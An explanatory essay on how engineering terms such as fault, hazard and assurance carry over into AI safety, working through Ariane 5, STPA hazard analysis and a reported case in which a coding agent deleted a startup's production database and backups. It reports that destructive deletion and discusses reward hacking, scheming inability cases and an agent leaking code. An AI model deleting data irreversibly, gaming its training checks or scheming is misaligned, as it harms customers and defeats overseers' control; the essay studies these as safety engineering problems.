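# Engineering terms in AI safety: how red teaming, hazard, robustness, defence in depth and assurance changed meaning

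## What dependability and security engineers mean by their terms

AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, takes many of its terms from older fields. Researchers who test AI models speak of hazards, robustness, red teaming, defence in depth and assurance. Engineers had already used these terms, some for decades, in work on aircraft, nuclear reactors and computer networks, where they have fairly exact meanings. An official who reads that a developer has "assured" a model may take the word in its old sense and believe more than the developer has shown. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) warned that this kind of borrowing can give people a false sense of safety.

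### Fault, error and failure

Dependability is the umbrella term. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines it as the ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust. A joint committee of specialists in fault-tolerant computing had taken up the definitions in 1980, and a 1992 book gave them in five languages. Under the 2004 definition, trust must be justified, so a system that has never broken down does not qualify until somebody has grounds for expecting that to continue. The paper also gives a second definition as a test of whether a system is dependable, which is that it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A dependable system may therefore fail occasionally, provided someone has settled how much failure is acceptable.

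The scheme relies mainly on three words that ordinary speech treats as synonyms. A *failure* is an event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. An *error* is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the established or supposed cause of an error.

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, involved a fault, an error and a failure, in that order. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, the rocket swerved, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the explosion to a few lines of software in the unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Those lines converted a 64-bit number, related to horizontal speed, into a 16-bit one, which can hold nothing above 32,767, and the programmers had not protected them against a number too large to fit. This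 fault came with the software from Ariane 4, where it lay dormant because the older rocket had a lower horizontal speed early in its flight. On Ariane 5 the number overflowed and put the unit in a wrong internal state, which was the error. The unit's failure was that it then shut down and sent out a diagnostic pattern instead of flight data.

For Avižienis and colleagues, the failure of a component is a fault in the larger system that depends on it. The chain therefore began again when the rocket's main computer read the diagnostic pattern as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limit. Many errors never cause a failure, because the program overwrites the bad value or never uses it.

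Not all engineers use these terms in this order. Khlaaf follows an international software vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human slip and a fault is the resulting defect in the software. Avižienis and colleagues count the slip itself as a fault and use "error" for the state of the system, though both put failure last.

They define faults very broadly. They sort faults by eight criteria, including whether people or nature caused them, whether they arose in development or in use, and whether anyone meant harm, and they arrive at 31 likely combinations. A cosmic ray that upsets a chip, a programmer's mistake, and a bad decision someone made to save money are all faults. An attack is a malicious fault from outside, and it normally needs a *vulnerability*, an internal fault that lets the outside one do damage.

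Dependability has several attributes. Availability is readiness for correct service, and reliability is the continuity of that service. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, and maintainability is the system's ability to be repaired and modified. Security combines availability and integrity with confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure. Robustness is a secondary attribute, defined as dependability in the face of external faults. The attributes can conflict. For example, halting every train at the first doubtful signal makes a railway safer but less available. The attributes are also matters of degree, so a proper specification states how often and how badly the system may fail, under which classes of fault and in which environment.

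### Safety and security

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) distinguish safety from security by the direction of harm. Both come from the assurance of critical systems such as flight controls, and they use what they call the classical sense of the words. Safety concerns harm that the system may do to its environment, meaning the people and things around it, and security concerns harm that the environment may do to the system. For example, a medical pump that gives the wrong dose because of a design flaw is a safety problem, while a stranger taking control of the pump over a network is a security breach.

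*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) compares the different work that safety and security problems require. Safety engineers study hazards and how parts fail, and their evidence includes failure rates and the range of hazards they have covered. Security engineers study assets, attackers and weak points. They draw up threat models, run penetration tests, and cite the attack paths they have closed as evidence. Zhao complains that Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both properties. A review panel told only of an *anquan* problem may ask whether the hazard analysis is complete and never notice that there is no threat model.

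Zhao says that the directional formula is not a complete definition. A security event can cause a safety accident, as when a cyberattack disables a train's brakes, and a remote diagnostic port that engineers fitted for safety can let an attacker in. Taken literally, the formula would also make a lightning strike on a data centre a matter of security, which is not how engineers usually use the word.

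Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, prefer to distinguish the two terms by intent, using safety for accidental harm and security for deliberate attack. They illustrate this with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that the receiver can tell whether noise has garbled it. The checksum doesn't protect against an intruder, who can alter the message and compute a new one; for that the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. The example shows that intent matters to an engineer because an adversary, unlike noise, adapts to the defence.

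The two divisions differ on misuse. Suppose a fraudster gets help from a chatbot that is working normally. The victims are harmed and the chatbot is not, so the case belongs to safety by the direction of harm, but the fraudster's malice suggests security. Lin and colleagues themselves note that the *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use under safety. The division by direction fits the 2004 definition better, since Avižienis and colleagues ask only whether the consequences are catastrophic, whatever kind of fault caused them.

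### Verification, validation and two kinds of failure

Engineers use *verification* to check whether a system meets its specification, and *validation* to check whether the specification describes a system that would serve its purpose.

The Ariane 5 failure shows the difference between the two. The partners in the programme had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the measuring unit's specification, which also required the processor to stop whenever the software hit an exception such as the overflow. The supplier built what the specification described, so on this point the unit would have passed verification even though the specification was wrong. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, nobody had tested the unit against the new rocket's countdown and flight path, and a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the problem.

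In their 2004 taxonomy, Avižienis and colleagues define failure as a departure from a system's function, meaning what people intend it to do, rather than from its written specification. A system can therefore comply fully with its specification and still fail. They call the defect in the specification a specification fault, and they concede that people may recognise one only from its consequences and may dispute whether a failure occurred.

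Testing is the most familiar form of verification, but for most systems nobody can try every possible input. The value of a test therefore depends on its *coverage*, meaning how well the test situations represent those the system will meet in use. Avižienis and colleagues doubted that anyone could check this precisely, because they thought it would require understanding the technology and its future use far better than people generally can.

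Engineers also distinguish random failures from systematic ones. Hardware fails at random. No one can predict when a given chip will break, but engineers can measure the failure rate across thousands of chips, which they express as a mean time between failures. A spare helps a lot, because two sound parts seldom break at once. Software doesn't wear out. Its failures are *systematic*, which in the car-safety standard ISO 26262, as Khlaaf quotes it, means that they have a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the documentation or something similar. Every copy of the software has the same flaw. Ariane 5 carried two measuring units, one active and one in reserve, with identical hardware and software. When the active unit shut down, the main computer couldn't switch to the reserve, which had stopped one 72-millisecond cycle earlier for the same reason. The Board traced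 the shutdown rule to a culture of planning only for random hardware failures. Shutting down a unit and switching to an identical one makes sense when a part breaks, but it doesn't help when both units share the same mistake.

Systematic failures can be hard to reproduce. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most of the flaws that survive in large programs show up only under rare combinations of conditions, so the resulting failures can look random. Machine-learning models look even more erratic, but Khlaaf argues that engineers should not treat them like parts that wear out, because measuring how often a model fails does not reveal the design problem that causes the failures.

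### Eight steps to a critical system

Bloomfield and Rushby condense the building of a critical system, one whose failure could kill, into eight steps. Their main example is an autopilot.

1. Engineers describe the environment: the aircraft, its aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how they fail, the other systems and people involved.
2. They write system requirements, which state the effects the system should have on that environment, such as holding altitude within a given range, and leave open how it is to achieve them.
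3. In hazard analysis they look for circumstances in which system and environment together could lead to harm, for instance a downward pitch that nobody commanded.
4. They write safety requirements, which set limits on the system and acceptable failure rates. In civil aviation one such rule is that no single fault may bring about a catastrophe.
5. They validate these requirements by checking that they remove or reduce every hazard. A remedy can create hazards of its own, as when a fire-suppression system fails, so engineers repeat the work until the list settles.
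6. They write a specification of how the system is to work.
7. They build the system and verify that the specification and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements.
8. They assemble an assurance case, a structured argument from the evidence of the other steps to the claim that the system is safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby know of no accident to a modern aircraft that came from step 7, although the industry verifies its software mainly by reviewing, analysing and testing code, with very little mathematical proof. They attribute all modern aircraft failures to step 5, sometimes with underlying weaknesses in steps 1 to 4. Their example is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which an automatic system, MCAS, pushed the nose down because of a bad reading from one sensor. Nobody had dealt with the likelihood and hazards of that single fault.

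Machine learning makes steps 6 and 7 hard as well. Developers train a model on data instead of writing out how it should work, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody then has strong knowledge of how it will operate in a particular instance. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) had made a similar argument about the neural networks of the time. A network learns its task from examples, so what it learns may differ from what the designers wanted, and complete verification is not feasible for inputs as varied as images and video.

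*Foundation models*, which developers train once and other people build into many products, create a separate difficulty with steps 1 to 5. A developer who does not know whether a model will be used in a hospital or a bank cannot describe its environment, and a hazard analysis requires that description. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that whoever builds the application is responsible for those five steps, but they suggest that model developers should at least work through some representative applications in detail. The difficulty is partly one of timing, because somebody can describe the environment once a particular company puts the model to a particular use.

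### A coding agent and three questions

Much of the argument about AI safety concerns *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as Anthropic's Claude models. Some of the evaluations developers run on them measure capability, such as whether a model could help someone break into a computer network. An *alignment evaluation* tests whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend, for example whether it will cheat on a task when cheating is rewarded. A *company safety framework* is a document in which a developer lists the severe risks it will test for and explains what it will do if a model comes too close to posing them. Several developers promised in the Seoul Commitments of May 2024 to publish such frameworks.

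A coding agent is a model connected to tools that let it run software as well as write it. A company might let such an agent change its live customer database. Staff would ask for a change in plain language, such as removing duplicate accounts, and the agent would work out the commands and run them on records that customers are using at that moment.

Something close to this went wrong in April 2026 at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the account of its founder, Jeremy Crane, that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and its backups with a single call to the hosting provider. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours. According to TechSpot's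 *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Crane emphasised the surrounding arrangements more than the model. The provider's interface asked for no confirmation, the backups sat on the same storage volume as the live data, and the agent had access to a token (a digital key) with very broad permissions.

In the older vocabulary, those three arrangements were dormant faults, and the agent's command activated them. The command itself was an external fault, a bad input from a user, if we define the system as the database and its hosting, but it was the product of an internal fault if the system is the company's whole operation, including the agent. Nobody attacked PocketOS, and the harm reached its customers, so by the directional split this was a safety failure. If an outsider had planted instructions in a file that the agent read, a security breach would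 have preceded the safety failure.

Three questions help clarify each borrowed term: what object it applies to, what people must specify beforehand, and what they may conclude from a good result. For safety in aviation, the answers are definite. The object is an aircraft, an engine or a propeller; Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the American regulator certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. Engineers specify the environment, the hazards and a tolerable failure rate beforehand. If the result is good, they may conclude that the chance of a critical failure is below, say, one in a billion per hour, and they can state how confident they are in that figure.

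Mohseni and colleagues use "dependability" quite differently, to mean a model's ability to keep its prediction errors low at test time. Their definition applies to a model rather than a system in service. An evaluator mainly has to specify a set of test data beforehand, and a good result supports a claim about errors on data of that kind.

Suppose the company with the customer database reads that its agent's model issued no destructive command in 990 of 1,000 practice tasks. That result describes the model in the developer's test environment. The developer fixed the tasks and the scoring in advance, but perhaps did not specify a particular workplace. The result applies to the database to the extent that the practice tasks resemble what the company's staff will ask for. Whether a command like those in the other ten runs would also delete the backups depends on the token, the confirmation step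 and the storage volume, and a test of the model alone includes none of these.

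## Safety and alignment

If the coding agent had done exactly what staff wanted in all 1,000 practice tasks, many AI researchers would call that evidence of alignment, and many would also call it evidence of safety. Current usage often merges the two terms. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a survey of research papers, counts 32 that define alignment in terms of safety constraints, such as requiring a model to refuse harmful requests even when users try to trick it. System safety engineers distinguish the two, and Khlaaf argued in 2023 that merging them has allowed developers to neglect safety.

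### Meeting a requirement and preventing harm

Khlaaf uses a definition of *value alignment* from earlier AI research, under which developers should design AI systems so that people can be sure the systems' goals and behaviour match human values throughout their operation. Khlaaf compares this with the engineering term *system requirement*, a statement of what a system must do to satisfy somebody's intent or needs. Because what people intend and need depends on their values, Khlaaf classes alignment as one kind of system requirement.

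Safety, by contrast, concerns harm to the system's environment. A system may cause such harm whether or not it does what its makers intended, so evidence that it meets their intent does not rule out harm. Khlaaf concludes that alignment is not sufficient for safety, and adds that it should not be treated as a subset of safety either.

Khlaaf illustrates this with a self-driving car. The system requirement is that the car must get into the correct lane for a turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would make any other road user travelling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Braking at that rate slows a vehicle by about 7 km/h every second. A car that cuts in sharply ahead of a van may meet the system requirement by reaching its lane in time, but break the safety requirement.

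Engineers derive the limit on braking from a hazard analysis, since it does not follow from the instruction to turn. They identify a possible collision, rate its likelihood and severity, and choose a measure to reduce the risk. That measure becomes a safety requirement. Khlaaf's labels can mislead, because a safety requirement is a requirement too. It differs from other requirements in where it comes from and whom it protects, which in this case includes the van's driver, who did not ask for a self-driving car.

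A system requirement for the coding agent might be to remove duplicate accounts when staff ask. Suppose someone asks on a busy morning, and the agent does what the person meant but deletes the duplicates in one large operation. This locks the customer table for twenty minutes, and staff at the rental counters can't look up bookings. A hazard analysis might have produced two safety requirements, that the agent delete records in small batches and that it delete nothing until a copy exists on storage the agent can't reach. The second would have helped PocketOS, whose backups sat on the same volume as its live data.

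### When human values include avoiding harm

A defender of alignment can reply that the person also wanted the counters to keep working, and that human values include not stranding customers. On that reading, an agent that strands customers was not aligned.

Khlaaf anticipated the reply that developers could specify values that rule out harm. Khlaaf answers that they would still need risk assessments and extra oversight, because complex systems that meet well-intentioned specifications go on causing harms nobody had explored. That is a good answer, but it changes the argument. Khlaaf began with definitions, and treated human values as roughly what the stakeholders want from the system. If "values" covers everything people care about, alignment and safety overlap a great deal. Khlaaf's argument still holds as a point about knowledge. Someone can be committed to not harming customers without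 knowing that a large deletion locks a table, which has to be learned by studying the particular database.

According to *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, researchers who define alignment through safety constraints apply those constraints through sets of harmful prompts, lists of requests to refuse and scoring rubrics. They often take the underlying standards from existing datasets without systematically checking whether those standards are valid or suit the people and setting in question. Alignment in this sense includes avoiding harm, but the list of harms may come from an old dataset rather than a study of the setting where people will use the model.

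Safety engineers themselves have not always drawn Khlaaf's distinction clearly. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) write that their field traditionally concentrated on failures and assumed that a system working as intended was safe. Autonomous vehicles made that assumption harder to maintain. According to Zhao, the car standard ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns unreasonable risk that can arise without any system failure, from performance limits or foreseeable misuse. For example, a camera may work to specification and still miss a pedestrian in low sun.

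### A misaligned goal as a design fault

Alignment researchers also worry that training will give a model a goal its developers never chose. A small-scale version is *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. For example, a coding agent that is rewarded during training when a database passes its checks might learn to delete any record that fails one.

In dependability terms, this learned habit is a systematic fault, which developers can remove only by changing the design or the training. It may lie dormant until someone gives the agent a database with many faulty records. Developers can expect such faults because, as Khlaaf argues, the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. If so, alignment research is partly an effort to prevent and remove faults, which is ordinary safety work. This counts against Khlaaf's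 claim that alignment is no part of safety, but not against the main claim, because a system can be free of one class of fault and still be dangerous.

Khlaaf and West (2025) would disagree. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they charge AI companies with co-opting the language of safety. They also argue that measures of alignment and capability concern a system's intent rather than the hazards that arise from the system, and that some of these measures rest on speculation about autonomous models. But engineers could reproduce the agent's habit of deleting faulty records and trace it to the training without such speculation, or supposing that the agent wants anything. Khlaaf and West's argument that these measures do not identify hazards in a particular context is stronger. The same habit is harmless if the agent has read-only access, but destroys customers' records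 if the agent can write to the live database.

McDermid and colleagues suggest a way to connect the two. They treat reward hacking and models' trouble with unfamiliar data as general causes of failure that engineers must translate into specific problems for each application. If a self-driving car moves from France to Germany, for instance, engineers would ask whether the road signs differ, whether similar signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, so that the car can detect them from the same distance. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative, and nobody has yet worked out the method for general-purpose models.

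*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) also describes misalignment in terms of risk, treating the potential for misalignment that remains after training and safeguards as a *residual risk*. Even after every available method has been used, this remaining potential is acceptable only if the risk of harm is limited and justified and the assessment stays open to revision. This resembles the international guide ISO/IEC Guide 51, quoted by Khlaaf and West, which defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Some safety researchers set a stricter aim. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) defines a safety claim as a claim that a system will avoid losses in every foreseen state of the system and its environment, and considers keeping losses below a tolerable probability to be only risk management.

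### Whether a model can be safe

The same habit can be harmless in one place and ruinous in another, and engineers of critical systems generally think a model cannot be called safe by itself. Bloomfield and Rushby reason that safety concerns hazards, which are in the environment. They compare software to the metal in an aircraft part, which should be of high quality whatever the part is for, and they think much of the discussion of AI assurance concerns this general kind of quality. *When Openness Fails* (2025) summarises the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's similar view that safety emerges from a whole system. In a self-driving car, it depends on how the brakes interact with the driving software, what braking distance the design enforces, and whether the dashboard alerts work.

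Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that the same act can be trivial in one context and catastrophic in another. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) contrasts a robot that spills water in a laboratory with one that spills it in the home of somebody who needs care. Even a simple component is hard to analyse without knowing its context. The car-safety standard ISO 26262 lets engineers analyse a "safety element out of context", and one of McDermid's team advised on such an analysis for a flat electric motor, which a carmaker might fit at each wheel, on the rear axle, or in some combination. McDermid and colleagues report that covering all the variations is more complex than analysing one actual design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

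Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *AI safety is not a model property* by considering misuse. A phishing email may just mention a deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails. They allow a few exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is wrong however it is used. They had also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew the example because a model cannot determine whether the person consented. They think the argument applies less strongly to accidents, which matters for the coding agent because it can inspect much of the database it is about to change.

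Another argument holds that a system can be safe only if there is a standard it could fail. Engineers rate a metal rod for a certain load over a certain range of temperatures. A rod that bends too far fails the test, so a pass is informative. Most language models have no comparable specification of what they must never do and where people must not use them. Testers can look for known problems, but without a specification no result counts as a pass or a fail. The problem with this argument is that a rod's strength does not depend on whether anyone has written a standard for it. A missing standard leaves people without grounds for calling a model safe, but it does not make the model dangerous.

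In *AI Safety Is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and sometimes on the wider system or the way people deploy it, so blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This is sensible advice about where to intervene, but it doesn't settle whether a model can be safe by itself. Replacing a car's brake pads can make the car safer without making brake pads safe by themselves.

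A better case for safety at the level of the model rests on harms that could follow in almost any setting. If a model could carry out an attack on a power grid by itself, the use its developer had sold it for would matter little. No change of setting would make a model dangerous in that respect if it could not carry out the attack with any tools or help it might realistically get. McDermid and colleagues describe this as an argument from *inability*, the claim that a model cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting. The capability thresholds in company safety frameworks depend on similar reasoning. An inability claim still has to account for context, because it must hold in every realistic setting. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that assuming the worst case is plausible when nobody knows how people will use a model, but they complain that the Seoul Commitments do not explain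 the choice of worst cases.

An inability claim must also specify what the model includes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme (pursue hidden goals against its developers' wishes). The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or the model with its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. The argument covered "internal deployment", but DeepMind did not fully specify which teams would use the model, for what purposes and under what oversight. These omissions matter because a model that cannot do something by itself may be able to do it with a memory and a command line.

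McDermid and colleagues propose using evaluations of a general-purpose model to support one argument about its abilities and safeguards, which would then feed into a separate argument about each system that uses the model. The coding agent's rate of destructive commands would belong in the argument about the model, and the company's backups and access tokens would belong in the argument about the system.

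### Which research counts as AI safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask what makes research count as AI safety research. Under their *Safety Conception*, a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. Under the *Engineering Conception*, it belongs to the extent that it applies the distinctive methods of safety engineering, such as hazard identification and risk analysis.

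Research on how models perform on altered inputs qualifies under both the Engineering Conception and the Safety Conception. The Engineering Conception excludes theoretical work on whether agents with very different goals would all tend to seek resources, conceptual work on alignment, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them. The Safety Conception includes all of these because they aim to prevent harm. It also includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation, which people often sideline by defining the field as the study of future catastrophes. It generally excludes work with some other aim than reducing harm, for example research on who may legitimately hold power over AI.

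Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition is compatible with Khlaaf's main point. They define a field by its aims, while Khlaaf is concerned with what people may claim about a system. Alignment research can therefore be AI safety research even though an aligned system may be unsafe.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the Safety Conception by asking which concept it would be best to have. They want one that explains why the central research projects belong together and helps reduce harm. They argue that the Engineering Conception explains the field poorly because it leaves out theoretical work that has been central to it. They also argue that the Engineering Conception would be less useful for reducing harm, because a community organised around engineering would neglect useful projects and experts, and because traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harms from autonomous agents.

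The argument about reducing harm is less secure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare the engineering community with one that ranks projects only by how much harm it expects them to prevent. Any restriction on such a ranking looks like a loss. But funders have to guess how much harm a project will prevent, and may guess badly. If engineering methods produce results that other people can check more easily, a community that favours them might prevent more harm than one that tries to judge every project on its merits.

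## Hazards, risk and dangerous capabilities

Engineers list beforehand what could go wrong with a particular system, which they call hazards, and how bad each would be. This is largely why other people can check their results. AI developers also use the word "hazard", but they usually start with a list of dangerous capabilities, which are things a model might be able to do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. An engineer and an AI evaluator who examine the same coding agent may therefore look for quite different problems.

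### What counts as a hazard

Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, a *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and *risk* is the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) sets out these definitions for AI researchers, along with *hazardous event*, an event that can cause harm. A can of petrol is a hazard, and someone dropping a match beside it is a hazardous event. The risk depends on where the can stands and how many people smoke nearby.

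The American military standard MIL-STD-882E, published as the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a *mishap*, meaning an unintended event that causes death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the severity of the mishap with its probability. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists a version amended in September 2023 as current.

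A third definition comes from Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on accidents in complex systems. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when the environment is at its worst. A *loss* is any harm, damage or cost that stakeholders find unacceptable, so it can include a ruined reputation or the result of a deliberate attack. Analysts who use this definition don't have to estimate how often the environment will be at its worst. They do have to describe each hazard as something the system's operators can change, such as an aircraft flying through a thunderstorm rather than the thunderstorm itself.

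The coding agent's ability to delete records is a hazard under Guide 51 because it is a potential source of harm. Under the military definition, the hazard would be a condition, such as the agent holding a key with permission to delete everything. An STPA analyst would describe a state of the whole system, in which somebody or something can delete the live records and no recoverable copy exists beyond its reach. Under any of the three definitions, an analyst has to know which database, key and backups the company has.

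### From a loss to a safety requirement

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes a four-step method in which analysts define the losses and hazards, model who controls what, identify commands that could be unsafe, and work out what might cause those commands. The following example, with invented figures, applies the method to a car-rental company that lets a coding agent maintain its customer database.

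The worst loss for PocketOS would be the permanent deletion of its customers' records. The hazard is a state in which the live records can be deleted and no recoverable copy is out of the agent's reach. Reversing the hazard gives the requirement that would have helped, a recoverable copy on storage the agent can't touch. Analysts call this requirement a constraint. A second constraint covers failures of the first: if the copy is missing or out of date, the system must detect this and block deletions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two layers of constraint in a study of a coding agent inside an AI company.

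Next the analysts draw the *control structure*. A staff member instructs the agent, the agent sends commands to the hosting provider's interface, and the interface changes the database. Information flows back as error messages, counts of changed records and the agent's report. An engineer can also revoke the agent's key.

The analysts then take each command in turn and ask how it could be unsafe. For the command to delete duplicate accounts, there are four possibilities:

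- The agent doesn't give the command when it should, and a customer with two accounts is charged twice.
- The agent gives the command in a harmful form, for example by deleting the whole storage volume.
- The timing or order is wrong, and the agent deletes accounts before the backup has finished.
- The command stops too soon or goes on too long. The agent halts halfway through merging accounts, and some bookings now belong to customers who no longer exist in the database.

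Not all of these lead to the permanent loss of records, so the analysts note which hazard each one belongs to. They then ask why the agent might delete the whole volume, which can happen without any part breaking. The agent may mistake the live database for a test copy with a similar name. As at PocketOS, the interface may require no confirmation and the agent's key may be too broad, perhaps because a narrower one took a week to arrange.

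Each cause suggests a safety requirement. The agent's key must not allow it to delete a storage volume. The interface must reject deletions unless a copy less than an hour old exists on separate storage. A named person must approve any command that would remove more than 500 records.

STPA produces requirements without rating the risk, but the military standard rates risk by severity and probability. Its severity categories run from Catastrophic (at least one death, or a loss of $10 million or more) through Critical ($1 million to $10 million) and Marginal ($100,000 to $1 million) to Negligible. Its probability levels run from Frequent to Improbable, plus Eliminated for hazards that no longer exist. If losing the records would cost the company $2 million, the severity is Critical.

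To estimate the likelihood, suppose staff ask for 1,000 changes a year and the agent issues a destructive command in one of every hundred, as it did in the practice tasks. Suppose also that one destructive command in twenty would delete both the records and the backups. The company should then expect 1,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 0.5 such accidents a year, or one every two years. Over a three-year service life, this fits the level Occasional, which means likely to happen sometime. Critical severity and Occasional likelihood give a risk level of Serious.

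A confirmation step that caught nine in ten of these commands would cut the frequency to once in twenty years, which is Remote, and lower the risk to Medium. A separate backup would not change the frequency, but if staff could then restore everything for $60,000, the severity would fall to Negligible and the risk to Low. These ratings depend on uncertain estimates. The figure of one in twenty is a guess, and if the true figure were one in two, the original risk would be High.

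The Department of Defense also ranks the remedies. The best is a design that removes the hazard, such as letting the agent work only on a copy. Design changes that reduce the risk come next, followed by engineered safety features and then warning devices. Procedures and training come last, and engineers should avoid relying on them alone when the severity is Critical or Catastrophic. An instruction telling the agent never to delete anything without asking resembles a procedure more than an engineered feature, so by this ranking the company shouldn't rely on it alone with $2 million at stake.

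### Starting from what a model can do

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that AI companies mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting in their safety frameworks as ways of identifying hazards, but do not describe a systematic method. Companies choose the capabilities that trigger their protective measures by imagining how a model could contribute to very large harms.

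Researchers call these imagined routes *threat models*. In computer security, a threat model describes who might attack a system, how and why. In AI safety, it often describes any route from a model to harm, with or without an attacker. Feakins and colleagues think the nearest term in Guide 51 is "hazardous event".

Khlaaf argues that threat modelling is a poor method for finding the harm a system may do to its surroundings, because security specialists designed it to protect a system from those surroundings. Khlaaf accepts that a threat can be one kind of hazard and that threat modelling can contribute to a larger safety assessment. AI researchers have partly avoided Khlaaf's objection by changing what the term means, since their threat models do describe harm to the outside world. But changing the meaning has not given them a method for finding all the relevant routes to harm. A security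 specialist who reads that a company has completed its threat modelling may also expect an account of attackers and their means.

Deleting records could hardly be listed as a dangerous capability, because every agent that maintains a database needs to do it. The rental company's agent could pass every test for such capabilities and still hold the wrong key. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) found similar problems when it applied STPA to software that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis. The hazards it identified included an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed with unresolved errors, both of which came from the software around the model.

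Conversely, a hazard analysis of a rental database would not cover whether the same model could help someone make a nerve agent. The rental company lacks the means to find out, but the developer can test for it.

### When a misspecified goal becomes a hazard

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, regard it as well established that a misspecified goal, one that differs from what the developers intended, is a hazard. They question how this fits with approaches that start from catastrophic capabilities. For example, a 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, considered only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a misspecified goal becomes a hazardous event only once the damage reaches billions of dollars,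 when someone could reasonably foresee a certain number of deaths, or only if the system is also superintelligent and scheming. They also ask who is supposed to decide.

Separating hazard from severity resolves much of the puzzle. Under Guide 51, any source of harm is a hazard, however small the harm, and analysts rate severity separately. Clymer and colleagues could reply that they had only limited their paper's scope, as engineers do when they deal with the worst hazards first.

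However, their limit is very high by engineering standards. The top category on the military scale, Catastrophic, begins at one death or $10 million, so an accident could fall into it and cost less than a hundredth of what Clymer and colleagues had in mind. Small accidents are also useful evidence. If an agent has learned in training to delete any record that fails a check, it might cost a rental company $2 million and a bank far more. An analysis confined to catastrophes has no obvious place for the rental company's accident, but engineers would enter it in a *hazard log*, a running record of hazards and what people have done about them, and might catch the behaviour before the bank bought the agent.

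The puzzle also depends on Guide 51's broad definition of a hazard. An STPA analyst would treat the misspecified goal as a possible cause of unsafe commands, and would use "hazard" only for the system state in which those commands could do damage. On that view, a goal by itself is never a hazard, however large the eventual loss.

### STPA at an AI company

Mylius tried STPA on other researchers' scenario in which an AI company uses a language-model agent for its own research and the agent might leak the company's code. Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, then followed one hazard through all four steps to demonstrate the method. This meant mapping which people and programs could command which others, and asking how each command could be unsafe.

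One such command was the order to shut the agent down. Staff who detected a leak might give the order too late, because managers wanted an urgent project finished and the security team had no authority to overrule them. An ordinary bug in a reset function could also cause harm, because nothing checked that the reset had worked. Testing the model alone would not reveal either problem.

Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. The exercise supports that modest claim, but it can't show how much STPA adds, because the original sketch wasn't meant to be exhaustive and nobody held an expert workshop on the same scenario for comparison. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

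Hazard analysis need not take much work. In a pilot at Google, two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in the ​company's systems. Google would probably have avoided at least four major incidents if it had known about these defects at the start. The pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, not frontier AI. Mylius recommends that AI companies try a similar pilot on one threat model and publish whichever hazard analysis method they use.

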